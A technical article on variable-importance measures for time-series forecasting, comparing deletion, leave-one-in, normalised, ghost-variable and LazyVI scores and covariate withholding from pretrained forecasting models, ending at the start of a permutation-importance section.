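Lags of one series carry overlapping information because most series change slowly. Suppose a temperature-like series has variance 1 and each value equals 0.95 times the previous one plus a random shock. The two neighbours of a reading in the middle of the input window together predict all but 5 per cent of its variance, so a reading with a coefficient of 1 scores only 0.05.

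When forecasting the next value of that same series, the second lag has a correlation of 0.90 with the target but a score of 0, because the first lag already contains all the information the second could add. Statisticians describe this with the partial autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and one of its lags after accounting for the lags in between.

Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, carry the idea over to machine-learning models. They replace one lag at a time with an estimate, leave the trained model as it is, and record the rise in error. The estimate can be a linear prediction from the other lags or a one-step forecast from the model itself, which gave the more stable results. They tested the second version on 1,000 simulated values of

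$$y_t = 0.4\,y_{t-1} + 0\,y_{t-2} - 0.5\,y_{t-3} + \text{noise}.$$

Lags 1 and 3 scored clearly above zero and lag 2 scored close to zero for both a classical time-series model and a neural network. This matches the ideal deletion scores for lags 1, 2 and 3, which are 0.053, 0 and 0.083 when the noise has variance 0.25. However, this was an easy case because the series contains no near-duplicates. For each lag, the other two leave more than 60 per cent of the variance unexplained.

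Seasonal series are correlated because they follow the same calendar. If the date and hour alone predict 90 per cent of the variance in temperature, temperature's score can be at most a tenth of what it would be without the calendar inputs. The score then measures the value of knowing how far the temperature is from normal for that date and hour. That is useful to an operator deciding whether to buy a temperature feed, but it greatly understates how much demand depends on temperature.

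The target's own past can also stand in for its causes. Suppose a cause $c_t$ has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive steps, and the target copies it one step later, so $y_{t+1} = c_t$. The latest value of the target, $y_t$, equals $c_{t-1}$, which predicts 81 per cent of the variance in $c_t$. The cause therefore scores only 0.19, even though it determines the target completely.

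Results from pretrained forecasting models fit this pattern. The benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) measures skill, the percentage by which a model's error is below a simple baseline's. On 42 tasks with covariates, using the covariates raised Chronos-2's skill from 40.9 to 47.0 per cent. On 35 tasks with several target series, letting it use the other series to forecast each one raised its skill only from 54.4 to 55.0 per cent.

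In a similar comparison in *t0*, covariates known in advance added 6.3 points of skill on 30 tasks, and covariates known only up to the forecast origin added 2.7 points on 12 tasks. Past covariates probably add less because the target's history already contains much of their information. But the evidence is indirect, because the two sets of tasks differ and neither comparison retrained the models. Chronos-2 also made little use of a covariate that revealed the future exactly, so a small gain may come from the model rather than the data.

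### What zero and non-zero scores justify

If both models make the best possible forecasts, a score above zero means that the variable carries information about the target that the other inputs lack. Ewald and colleagues prove this for squared error and apply it to 731 days of bicycle rental data with 12 features. From a random forest's deletion scores, they conclude that at least the weather situation, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are informative even when the model has all the other features. This conclusion requires the forests to forecast nearly as well as possible, because a badly tuned smaller model can also produce a positive score.

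A score of zero means either that the forecast doesn't depend on the variable or that the other inputs can replace it, and the score alone can't show which factor in the formula is zero. The score also applies only to the test conditions. Two weather feeds from the same supplier may each score zero while both are working, but a storm could interrupt both at once. An operator might therefore keep a duplicate feed from a different supplier.

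Under squared error, an input can also score zero even though it carries information about uncertainty. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which one input sets the average of the target and another affects only its spread. Deleting the second input doesn't change the best forecast of the average, so that input scores zero. A forecaster who also publishes a range around each forecast would still need it.

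A variable with a small score can still matter to the forecast. In the noisy-copy simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the target was $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus noise, and $X_3$ was nearly identical to $X_4$. They list $X_5$ as the only variable that is informative given all the others, but strictly $X_4$ is too. Its ideal score is 0.02, against about 2 for $X_5$, so it would barely show on a chart scaled to the largest score. But the noise variance is only 0.01, so deleting $X_4$ would triple the squared error of the best possible forecast.

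A variable's score doesn't show whether it has a causal effect on the target. Rain makes a river rise, but it may score zero in a model that includes a gauge a little way upstream, because the rain has already raised the level there. A variable can also score high without affecting the target.

In *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, a post on the European Geosciences Union's blog, hydrologist Emma Ford describes using random forests with her colleagues to estimate the size of winter floods in British river catchments. They added predictors in groups, starting with location and then weather patterns, catchment characteristics and precipitation, and examined how the fitted models' reliance on each predictor changed. Ford found no single answer to which variables matter most. Latitude and longitude can help a model encode regional patterns without directly affecting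 floods, and she warns against treating their importance as physical causation.

### Runoff in 101 Finnish catchments

Seppä, Klotz and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of deletion on the same forecasting problem in *Feature importance for deep learning rainfall-runoff modeling in the boreal zone*. They predicted daily runoff in 101 Finnish catchments (areas of land that drain into a river) whose rivers have little or no artificial regulation. The inputs were 13 daily weather variables and static attributes such as soil type and the share of the catchment covered by lakes. The number of static attributes is 36 in the conference abstract and 24 in the slides.

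The model was an ensemble of ten long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which are neural networks that read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. Each network learned from all the catchments together. Training used data from 1989 to 2007, validation used 2009 to 2012, and testing used 2014 to 2020.

They measured accuracy with the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which hydrologists use to compare predicted and observed flows:

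$$\text{KGE} = 1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+(a-1)^2+(b-1)^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, $a$ is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the observations, and $b$ is the same ratio for the means. Perfect predictions score 1. Predictions score 0.86 if their correlation with the observations is 0.9, their standard deviation is 10 per cent too small and their mean is correct. A higher KGE is better, so a variable's importance is the fall in KGE after it is deleted.

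The study used three designs, all with retraining:

- Leave-one-out deletes a single variable.
- Leave-one-group-out deletes a variable together with every other variable correlated with it. The threshold was a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, above 0.24 in either direction.
- Leave-one-in adds one variable to a smaller model. Weather variables joined a model that had only static attributes, and static attributes joined a model that had only weather.

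| Inputs | Mean KGE | Change from full model |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.85 | – |
| All except precipitation | 0.74 | −0.11 |
| Weather only, no static attributes | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Weather and lake area | 0.79 | −0.06 |

Precipitation was the only variable that caused a substantial loss when deleted alone. But when Seppä and colleagues added variables one at a time, snow was the most important. For several measures of average and high flow, snow-related information mattered more than precipitation everywhere except the southwest coast. This puts the boundary of the area where snow matters more much further south than earlier research had suggested.

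The choice of inputs helps explain the difference. The 13 weather variables include three measures of the amount of snow and four of temperature, but only one precipitation series. A network that loses one snow series still has two others, and it can also estimate the snowpack from past precipitation and temperature. No other input records how much rain fell. Precipitation's high deletion score may therefore be partly due to the dataset having only one record of it. If the inputs had included a second precipitation series, deleting either one might have made the forecasts only slightly worse.

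Lake area shows the same contrast. Adding it to the weather-only model raised the KGE by 0.12, recovering two thirds of the loss from removing all the static attributes, but deleting it from the full model caused no substantial loss. One likely reason is that the static attributes also include the shares of forest, wetland, cropland and other land cover. These shares add up to roughly the whole catchment, so a network can estimate the lake share from the rest.

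Averages over all the catchments also hide local differences. Removing the static attributes caused the greatest loss in catchments far from the average, particularly those with large lakes, so a forecaster responsible for one such river would learn little from the national mean. Seppä and colleagues conclude that each design measures a different aspect of importance and that none is enough alone.

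### Deleting correlated variables together

Group deletion removes the variables that can replace one another in a single step. In the running example, deleting $x_1$ and $x_2$ together removes the term $x_1 + 0.8x_2$, whose variance is

$$1 + 0.64 + 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 3.16.$$

The separate scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to only 0.16. The missing 3.00 comes from information that both variables contain, which deleting only one of them does not remove.

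The group score doesn't show how much of the 3.16 belongs to each variable, and the analyst has to decide which variables to group. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one variable, adding the input most correlated with the group, rescoring, and repeating until the group contains every input. Starting from $x_1$, the scores are 0.0975 for $x_1$ alone, 3.16 with $x_2$, and 3.41 with all three inputs. The score jumps when $x_2$ is added because, with only $x_1$ removed, the model could use $x_2$ in its place. If the forecasts are the best possible, the score never falls as the group grows.

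Groups based on correlation can also give credit to a useless variable. Suppose a fourth input follows $x_1$ closely but has a coefficient of zero. Its group contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, so its group score is 3.16. The same can happen in the Finnish design, which builds a separate group around each variable. According to the slides by Seppä and colleagues, the group results mostly reflect the leave-one-in scores and the correlations. Groups that correspond to a decision, such as all the series lost if the operator cancelled one weather subscription, are easier to interpret.

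### Adding variables one at a time

The leave-one-in score gives each variable full credit for information it shares with the others. Adding $x_1$ to a model with no inputs, which always predicts the average, lowers the error by 3.0976. Adding $x_2$ instead lowers it by 3.0625, and adding $x_3$ by 0.25. By this score, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are far ahead of $x_3$, as their coefficients would suggest. But the three scores add up to 6.41, while all three variables together lower the error by only 3.41, because the information that $x_1$ and $x_2$ share is counted twice.

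The result depends on the starting model. If it already contains $x_2$, adding $x_1$ lowers the error by only 0.0975, the same as its deletion score. A forecaster should usually start from the target's own past and the calendar, since both are free and almost always available. Without them, any covariate with a yearly cycle would seem more important because it indicates the season.

The starting model can also depend on the practical question. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has measured several biomarkers, substances that may indicate a disease. Leave-one-in scores from an empty model show which biomarkers are related to the disease, while deletion scores show which ones the others can't replace. To find out whether three cheap tests could replace an expensive one, the doctor can start with a model that uses the cheap tests and see how much it improves when the expensive one is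 added.

Using both the addition and deletion scores distinguishes cases that either score alone would not. Precipitation in Finland scored high when deleted, so its information is unique. Snow and lake area scored high when added and low when deleted, so other inputs share their information. A low score when added and a high score when deleted suggests that a variable helps only in combination with others.

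Some useful variables score zero both when added to an empty model and when deleted from the full one. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026), a study of why medical treatments work better for some patients than for others, lists the conditions under which each score is close to zero. Both are close to zero when a variable helps only in combination with some of the others but not with all of them. If the target is the earlier $uv + 0.5w$ plus noise and the model has a second copy of $u$, adding $u$ to an empty model does not reduce the error, because $u$ is useless without $v$. Deleting $u$ from the full model does not increase the error, because the copy remains. But adding $u$ to a model that has only $v$ and $w$ halves the error, from 2 to 1.

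### Dividing out the correlation

Since the score in a linear model is the squared coefficient times the unpredictable variance of $x_j$, dividing by that variance leaves the squared coefficient. This is Verdinelli and Wasserman's normalised score:

$$\frac{\text{score}_j}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_j-\nu_j)^2\big]}.$$

In the running example, the correlation-adjusted score is 1, 0.64 and 0.25 for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, whatever the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Calculating it requires one further model per variable, to predict that variable from the other inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the squared coefficient a clear measure of importance in a linear model, but acknowledge that others may disagree.

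The normalised score measures how strongly the forecast responds to a one-unit change in the variable while the others stay fixed, rather than how much accuracy a forecaster would lose without it. The score therefore depends on the variable's units. Converting a temperature series from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides its normalised score by 3.24 but leaves its deletion score unchanged, so the analyst should first rescale all inputs to the same variance.

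Dividing by a small number also magnifies noise. With 1,000 independent test observations and the best possible forecasts, the standard error is about 0.02 for the deletion score of $x_1$ and about 0.21 for its normalised score. For a perfect duplicate, the normalised score becomes zero divided by zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it reasonable to say that the separate importance of such a variable cannot be estimated.

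Fitted models can also bias the estimated score. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a target that depended on one input with coefficient 5 and on 20 correlated inputs with coefficient −2. The correct normalised score is 25 at any correlation below 1, but estimates from standard random forests fell further below 25 as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals largely corrected this. In nonlinear models, even the true normalised score can change with the correlation, though often by less than the deletion score does.

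### Imagining independent inputs

The decorrelated score asks how important $x_j$ would be if it were independent of the other inputs and the relationship between inputs and target stayed the same. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, proposed the idea, and their later paper divides it by the variance of $x_j$:

$$\frac{1}{\text{Var}(x_j)}\iint \big(\mu(x_j,z)-\mu_0(z)\big)^2\,p(x_j)\,p(z)\,dx_j\,dz.$$

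Here $z$ stands for the other inputs, and $\mu_0(z)$ is the average forecast when $z$ is fixed and $x_j$ varies over its whole distribution. To estimate the score, an analyst pairs $x_j$ from one day with the other inputs from another and measures how much the forecast changes with $x_j$. In a linear model the score is again the squared coefficient, so the running example gives 1, 0.64 and 0.25.

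Many of these pairs, however, never occur in reality. In the running example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 1 in only about one observation in 640, but would differ by that much 48 per cent of the time if they were independent. Almost half the calculation would then rely on forecasts for combinations the model has practically never seen, such as a January temperature with a July level of sunshine. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a "Faustian bargain" because it removes the effect of correlation but introduces bias from these regions with almost no data.

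Their simulations support the objection. In one example, the target was five times an input plus noise, and a second input was close to three times the square of the first. The decorrelated score was much too low. In the 2021 paper, they tried several estimates on four problems with 10,000 observations each, and none worked well on all four. The most reliable estimate assumed a simpler form for the model, but when it used linear regressions, its confidence intervals still missed the true value in every run of one problem.

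Verdinelli and Wasserman also tried removing the inputs most correlated with $x_j$ before scoring it, with disappointing results. One possible reason is that, as in the running example, $x_1$ takes over the effect of $x_2$ once $x_2$ is removed. It then scores 3.0976, which is neither its value to the full model nor its squared coefficient. They recommend the normalised score as the simplest and most reliable choice.

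### Sharing the credit through independent factors

Du and colleagues took a different approach in work first released in 2025. Their disentangled importance divides shared information among the inputs that carry it, in three steps:

1. Convert the inputs into the same number of independent factors, changing the values as little as possible.
2. Score each factor. No factor can replace another, so correlation doesn't reduce these scores.
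3. Pass each factor's score back to the original inputs according to how strongly each input varies with that factor.

For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_j$ and normally distributed inputs of variance 1, the calculation has a closed form. Let $S$ be the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is the correlation matrix. The score of factor $k$ is $c_k^2$, where $c_k = \sum_j S_{kj}\beta_j$, and the score of input $j$ is $\sum_k S_{kj}^2c_k^2$.

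In the running example, the entries of $S$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.810 on the diagonal and 0.586 off the diagonal. The two factors score 1.636 and 1.524, which add up to the group score of 3.16. Redistributing the factor scores to the inputs gives 1.598 to $x_1$ and 1.562 to $x_2$.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-variable-out score | 0.0975 | 0.0624 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
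| Leave-one-in score, from an empty model | 3.0976 | 3.0625 | 0.25 | 6.41 |
| Normalised or decorrelated score | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.89 |
| Disentangled importance | 1.598 | 1.562 | 0.25 | 3.41 |

Only the disentangled values add up to 3.41, the total reduction in error from using all three inputs. All the measures agree on $x_3$ because it is independent of the other two inputs.

Because disentangled importance shares credit among correlated inputs, a variable with no effect of its own can receive some. In one simulation by Du and colleagues, the target is $5x_1$ plus noise, and a second input that doesn't affect the target has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. By the formula above, $x_1$ receives 17 and the second input receives 8. The inputs' deletion scores are 9 and 0, respectively. A forecaster choosing which series to keep should use the deletion scores, as Du and colleagues also say.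 Disentangled importance is meant to describe where the predictive information appears among correlated measurements, and it doesn't establish causes.

The result also depends on how the analyst constructs the factors. For two identical inputs, Du and colleagues use one factor equal to the shared input and a second that is pure noise. Each input then receives all of the shared importance, whereas under the formula for normal inputs each share approaches half as the correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues recommend reporting the chosen settings and checking whether the ranking changes under different ones. Their confidence intervals assume independent observations.

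## Deleting a variable without retraining the model

Scoring ten covariates by deletion took 660 training runs in the earlier example, which is too many for a large neural network. The cheapest way to avoid them is to keep the trained model and overwrite the variable's column with its average. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, show what this does in a linear model with normally distributed inputs. The score becomes

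$$\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$$

instead of $\beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[(x_j-\nu_j)^2]$, so it no longer reflects what the other inputs can replace. In the running example, $x_1$ scores 1 instead of 0.0975.

This shortcut can overstate the ideal score but can't understate it. Once the variable is overwritten, the model's forecast depends only on the remaining inputs, so its expected squared error can't be lower than that of the best possible forecast from those inputs. The methods below try to get closer to that best forecast without training a new model for each deletion.

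### Correcting the full network

Gao and colleagues correct the trained network for each missing variable. Their method, LazyVI, has five steps:

1. Train the full network once, which gives its parameters $\theta$.
2. Overwrite variable $j$ with its training average, and record the error $e_i$ that the full network now makes on each training example.
3. For each example, compute the gradient $g_i$, which lists how much the forecast would change if each parameter changed slightly.
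4. Find the parameter change $\omega$ that minimises
$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(e_i-\omega\cdot g_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2.$$
5. Add $\omega$ to $\theta$, measure the corrected network's error on the test data, and subtract the full network's error.

Step 4 is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients. It has a direct solution, so it doesn't need the many small updates of ordinary network training. Gao and colleagues choose $\lambda$ separately for each variable by cross-validation, which a forecaster would have to run in time order.

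In a linear model the gradient is the list of inputs, so the correction in the running example is a linear regression on the inputs. Overwriting $x_1$ with its average of zero leaves an error of $x_1$ plus noise. Regressing that error on $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives coefficients of 0.95 and 0. Adding these to the original 0.8 and 0.5 gives $1.75x_2 + 0.5x_3$, which is exactly the refitted model. With a penalty of 0.1, the 0.95 shrinks to 0.864 and the score rises from 0.0975 to 0.105. With an extremely large penalty there is no correction, and the score is 1, as with plain overwriting.

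The method relies on a linear approximation, so the reduced model's parameters have to be close to the full model's. When Gao and colleagues linearised a network around random parameters instead of trained ones, the scores were much less accurate. Their proof also requires independent observations and a wide network, with a hidden layer that grows with the square root of the number of training examples. In simulations, wider networks gave more reliable confidence intervals but took longer to compute.

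In a classification problem with four inputs and 1,000 observations, LazyVI took 0.6 seconds on average, including the search for $\lambda$, while full retraining took 7.5 seconds. Both gave reliable confidence intervals. LazyVI saved less time in a test on 220 ocean temperature readings, where Gao and colleagues removed increasing shares of the inputs. It took 1.8 seconds, and retraining took 3.2 seconds.

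They also forecast winter precipitation in the southwestern United States from ten indices of ocean temperature, using simulated climate data. Several of the indices describe El Niño and are nearly identical. Overwriting greatly exaggerated the importance of two of them, Niño 3 and Niño 3.4, while LazyVI gave scores much closer to those from retraining.

The networks in the main experiments had only two or three layers. For larger networks, Gao and colleagues suggest starting from the full model's parameters and training briefly without the variable. When they tried this on handwritten digit images, a single training step gave nearly the same accuracy as full retraining and was five times faster. They have no theoretical guarantee for this version. A forecaster using it should give the full model the same extra training. Otherwise, if the full model had not finished training, deletions would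 look harmless.

Either version replaces the 660 training runs with 60 runs of the full model and 600 short corrections. In recursive elimination, a forecaster could use corrections to choose each deletion and then retrain fully once per round. With ten variables, this would take 10 full fits instead of 55, and approximation errors would not build up from round to round.

### Training one network to cope with missing inputs

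Another approach is to hide inputs at random during training, so that the network learns to forecast without them. Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, trained one network this way to predict every series in a dataset from the past of all of them. To test whether series $i$ helps predict series $j$, they set the whole past of series $i$ to zero and compared the errors in forecasting $j$ with and without that past.

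They tried three training designs:

- The network always sees all the series. The only random element is dropout in its hidden layers, which switches off some of its internal units at each step.
- Each training step makes two forecasts, one from all the series and one with a random selection hidden, and the network learns from both errors.
- Each step makes one forecast, with a random selection of series hidden.

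In the last two designs, at least one series always stays visible. An ideal network trained this way with squared error would make the best possible forecast from the visible series, because every pattern of hidden series has its own training examples. Hiding one series would then give that series's exact leave-one-variable-out score.

A real network has to compromise between patterns of hidden variables. In the running example, the coefficient of $x_2$ should be 0.8 when $x_1$ is visible and 1.75 when it is hidden. A purely linear network has only one coefficient for $x_2$, so the network must be flexible enough to adjust when an input is missing. With ten variables, there are 1,023 patterns with at least one visible. If each variable is hidden with a probability of one half, only about 1 per cent of training steps hide exactly one. An analyst who wants only deletion scores would do better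 to hide at most one variable at a time, which leaves 11 patterns to learn.

Sultan and Ombao tested the method on simulated series with known links. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a real link scores higher than an absent one. With three series of 1,000 steps, the area was 1.00 both when one series drove two others and when two series drove a third. When the first drove the second and the second drove the third, the area averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over three datasets.

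They also found that the first design, without hidden inputs, could recover the links in a linear system and in a 20-variable model of chaotic dynamics. That result shows only that the design can detect links, not that it scores them accurately. A network trained without missing inputs hasn't learned to compensate for them, so setting a series to zero amounts to overwriting it. In the running example, this design would detect all three variables but exaggerate the score of $x_1$ tenfold.

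To judge uncertainty, Sultan and Ombao keep the hidden-layer dropout on at test time, repeat each forecast many times, and count how often the error is lower with the series than without it. Because all the repetitions use the same test period, a result of 100 per cent shows only that dropout noise doesn't affect the comparison, and a different test year could still reverse it. Applying the Diebold-Mariano test to the two sets of losses would address that.

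### Replacing a variable with its prediction

The average of a column is a poor substitute for a variable because it ignores the other inputs. *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables* (Delicado and Peña, 2019) instead uses the variable's expected value given the other inputs, called its ghost variable. The forecasting model stays fixed, and the only extra work is fitting one small model per variable to predict it from the others.

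In a linear model with the true coefficients, this gives exactly the leave-one-variable-out score. Replacing $x_j$ with $\nu_j$ changes the forecast from $\mu$ to $\mu - \beta_j(x_j-\nu_j)$, so the new error is $(y-\mu) + \beta_j(x_j-\nu_j)$. The two parts are uncorrelated, and the mean squared error therefore rises by

$$\beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x_j-\nu_j)^2\big],$$

which is the formula from the previous section. In the running example, the ghost of $x_1$ is $0.95x_2$, and the forecast becomes $0.95x_2 + 0.8x_2 + 0.5x_3$, the same as after refitting. For ordinary least squares the match is exact even with estimated coefficients, provided the analyst fits both regressions to the same training data.

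| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | 0.0975 | 0.0624 | 0.25 |
| Overwriting with the average | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| LazyVI with a penalty of 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.25 |
| Ghost variable | 0.0975 | 0.0624 | 0.25 |

The ghost score can be too high in nonlinear models. Suppose $y = x^2$ plus noise, where $x$ is standard normal and independent of the other inputs. The ghost of $x$ is 0, so the fixed model forecasts 0, while a refitted model would forecast 1, the average of $x^2$. The ghost score is therefore 3, while the true deletion score is 2.

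The autorelevance function from the previous section applies ghost variables to the lags of a single series. Cardenas and colleagues preferred a version that replaces each lag with the model's own forecast of it from earlier values. This version no longer matches deletion exactly, even in a linear model, because the forecast uses different information than the model's remaining inputs contain.

For the autoregressive series in that section, the ideal one-step scores for lags 1 to 3 are 0.040, 0 and 0.063, compared with deletion scores of 0.053, 0 and 0.083. The one-step scores for lags 1 and 3 are lower because the forecast of each lag uses values older than the model's three inputs. The one-step score can also be higher. For a reading in the middle of a window of the slowly changing temperature series described earlier, it is about 0.098 and the deletion score is 0.05, because the one-step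 forecast does not use the reading that came just after.

Cardenas and colleagues also tried three harder series:

- **A series with moving-average terms.** Its expected value is a weighted sum of its own past, with weights of 0.60, 0.28 and −0.70 on the first three lags. The method ranked lags 1 and 3 highest. With a classical time-series model it gave lag 2 a small but visible score.
- **A nonlinear series driven by lags 1, 12 and 13.** A neural network gave the clearest result, with these three lags on top. The rise in squared error separated them from the others better than the average squared change in the forecast.
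- **Monthly airline passengers from 1949 to 1960.** Both a seasonal statistical model and a neural network picked out lags 1, 12 and 13, which suits monthly data with a yearly cycle. The network also gave weight to lag 9.

They caution that a poor forecasting model makes the scores misleading. Such a model can distort the one-step version twice, because it produces both the substitute value and the final forecast.

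The autorelevance function covers only the lags of the target, and Cardenas and colleagues leave other covariates for future work. To extend it to temperature, a forecaster would have to replace the whole temperature series at once, predicting every value from the other series. Replacing one reading at a time would give near-zero scores, as described earlier for separate lags.

### Withholding covariates from a pretrained model

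Some pretrained forecasting models accept whatever covariates the user has, so deleting a variable only means leaving it out of the input. A recent example is *t0*, which was pretrained on real and synthetic series with different numbers of covariates, including decoys that carried no information about the target. Its parameters stay fixed for new datasets, and it infers how a covariate relates to the target from the past values in its input.

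The skill gains reported earlier for Chronos-2 and t0 come from *fev-bench*. The table adds TabPFN-TS and converts each gain into a change in the model's own error. For example, a rise in skill from 40.9 to 47.0 per cent means the error fell from 59.1 to 53.0 per cent of the baseline's, a drop of 10 per cent.

| Model | Tasks | Skill without covariates | Skill with covariates | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
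| Chronos-2 | 42 with covariates that vary over time | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | The same 42 | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |
| t0-alpha | 30 with covariates known in advance | 36.7% | 43.0% | 10% |
| t0-alpha | 12 with past covariates only | 32.9% | 35.6% | 4% |

TabPFN-TS, a forecaster built on a pretrained model for tables, accepts only covariates known in advance, so all of its gain comes from tasks that have them. For t0-alpha, the smaller t0 model, the 95 per cent interval for the gain is 2.2 to 10.9 points for covariates known in advance and 1.0 to 4.2 points for past covariates.

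Individual tasks differ widely from the averages. Grid operators' forecasts of load and of solar and wind generation cut t0-alpha's error on German electricity prices by 51 per cent. Promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43 per cent on a drugstore chain's daily sales. But on 11 of the 30 tasks with covariates known in advance, giving the model those covariates raised its error, by up to 15 per cent.

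The developers of t0 also checked whether the model used the timing of the German covariates. They shifted both series by up to 64 hours in either direction, and the error rose steadily with the shift. A 16-hour shift roughly doubled the error, to about what it was without covariates. Shuffling the hours still gave better forecasts than removing the covariates, apparently because the shuffled values still showed the covariates' general level.

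*EnergyBench* (2026) tested ten pretrained models on live forecasts of European power markets from 2 October to 2 November 2026, and all ten also forecast more accurately with covariates. In *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), removing the covariates raised the average error of Chronos-2 and two other models by about 1 kilowatt each. The error of TabPFN-TS rose from 4.1 to 5.0 kilowatts.

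All these comparisons are group deletions that remove every covariate at once, so they give little information about any single covariate. For example, the 51 per cent for German prices doesn't show how much of the gain came from the load forecast and how much from wind and solar.

### Whether withholding counts as refitting

For one family of models, withholding a variable is the same as refitting without it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) studies one of them, TabPFN, the pretrained table model behind TabPFN-TS. TabPFN reads the training examples and the new inputs together and predicts in a single pass, without changing its parameters. It learns from the dataset during that pass, so removing a column from both the training examples and the new inputs gives exactly the forecasts it would make if the column had never existed.

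The same reasoning applies to Chronos-2 and t0 when they forecast a new series without further training. In the two-thermometer example, withholding A lets the model find the relationship between B and demand in the past data, which overwriting A in a fixed regression would not allow. The reasoning no longer applies if the model has been fine-tuned with the covariates present, as Kaljevic and colleagues did. The adjusted parameters may then depend on the deleted covariate, so a proper deletion requires fine-tuning again without it.

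Even an exact refit measures only what the refitted model can learn from a covariate. Chronos-2 learned almost nothing from a covariate that revealed the future values of a random walk. Ghoroghchian and colleagues also found that adding the upstream gauge barely changed Chronos-2's forecasts for the Delaware River, while the small linear model, trained on the river data, followed the rises in the water level.

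*Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026) found that Chronos-2 responds too weakly to covariates with delayed effects. Further training on simulated systems largely fixed this for other simulated systems, but not for most measured systems. The paper also notes that a model that relates the target only to the covariate's value at the same moment cannot represent a delay.

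The choice of model can therefore change the score. In *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (2026), TabPFN-TS used covariates better than Chronos-2 in simple synthetic tasks, especially at short horizons, although Chronos-2 is more accurate on *fev-bench* as a whole. A covariate could rank high with one model and low with the other on the same data.

### Deleting one covariate at a time

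Few studies seem to withhold single covariates from a pretrained forecaster and report the loss of accuracy. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) come close in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*. They forecast a German grid operator's electricity load a day ahead, using temperature, solar irradiance, and an indicator for Sundays and holidays as covariates. They ran Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS with every combination of these three covariates and four periods of past load, 128 in all.

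For single inputs, however, they used Shapley values to measure how much the forecasts changed, not how much the error rose. For Chronos-2, holidays accounted for 4.5 per cent of the total attribution, temperature for 3.6 per cent and irradiance for 2.7 per cent. The three covariates' combined share was only 11 per cent, yet withholding them all raised the average error from 156 to 214 megawatts, or 37 per cent. Past load gets most of the attribution because it sets the general level of every forecast, while the covariates correct errors that past load can't. An operator would see larger errors in practice, because the weather inputs were reconstructions of the actual weather, not forecasts.

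Deletion scores would need only four of the 128 combinations: all the inputs, and all the inputs except each covariate in turn. At the reported speeds, a year of daily forecasts for these four would take Chronos-2 about a minute and a half and TabPFN-TS more than two hours. Training a Transformer on almost nine years of the same data took 19 minutes, so four training runs would take about 77 minutes, less than TabPFN-TS needs. That Transformer also had a slightly lower error than either pretrained model, so withholding covariates from a pretrained model isn't always faster or more accurate than retraining.

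Other studies examine one series at a time without deleting it from a full model. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) tried to use Chronos-2, without further training, to infer which series influence which. The results were too noisy for practical use, partly because the model didn't preserve each variable's identity.

*Prediction and Causality of functional MRI and synthetic signal* (2025) used TimesFM, a pretrained model, to forecast each series and then tested whether the lags of another series explained the remaining errors. This is closer to a leave-one-in score, and it can miss useful variables that are correlated with the first model's inputs. Suppose the first model in the running example uses only $x_2$. Adding $x_1$ and refitting lowers the error by 0.0975, but regressing the first model's errors on $x_1$ alone lowers it by only 0.0095, because that regression can't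 reduce the weight the first model gave $x_2$.

A forecaster can check a withheld score by training a small model on the same data with and without the covariate. If the covariate improves the small model much more than the pretrained one, as it did on the Delaware River, the pretrained model is probably missing information in the covariate. If it improves both only a little, the other inputs probably already supply that information, although both models could be missing the same relationship.

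## How permutation importance differs

Permutation importance also leaves the trained model alone. The analyst shuffles one variable's values across the test samples, so that each forecast uses a value from some other moment, and records how much the error rises. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 together with random forests, and it remains popular, partly because it needs only one trained model. In symbols,

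$$\text{perm}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(\hat f(x^{j}_{\pi(i)},\,x_i^{-j}),\,y_i\big)-\ell\big(\hat f(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the sample that supplies variable $j$ to sample $i$. All the other inputs and the outcome $y_i$ stay as they were.

### Swapping whole windows

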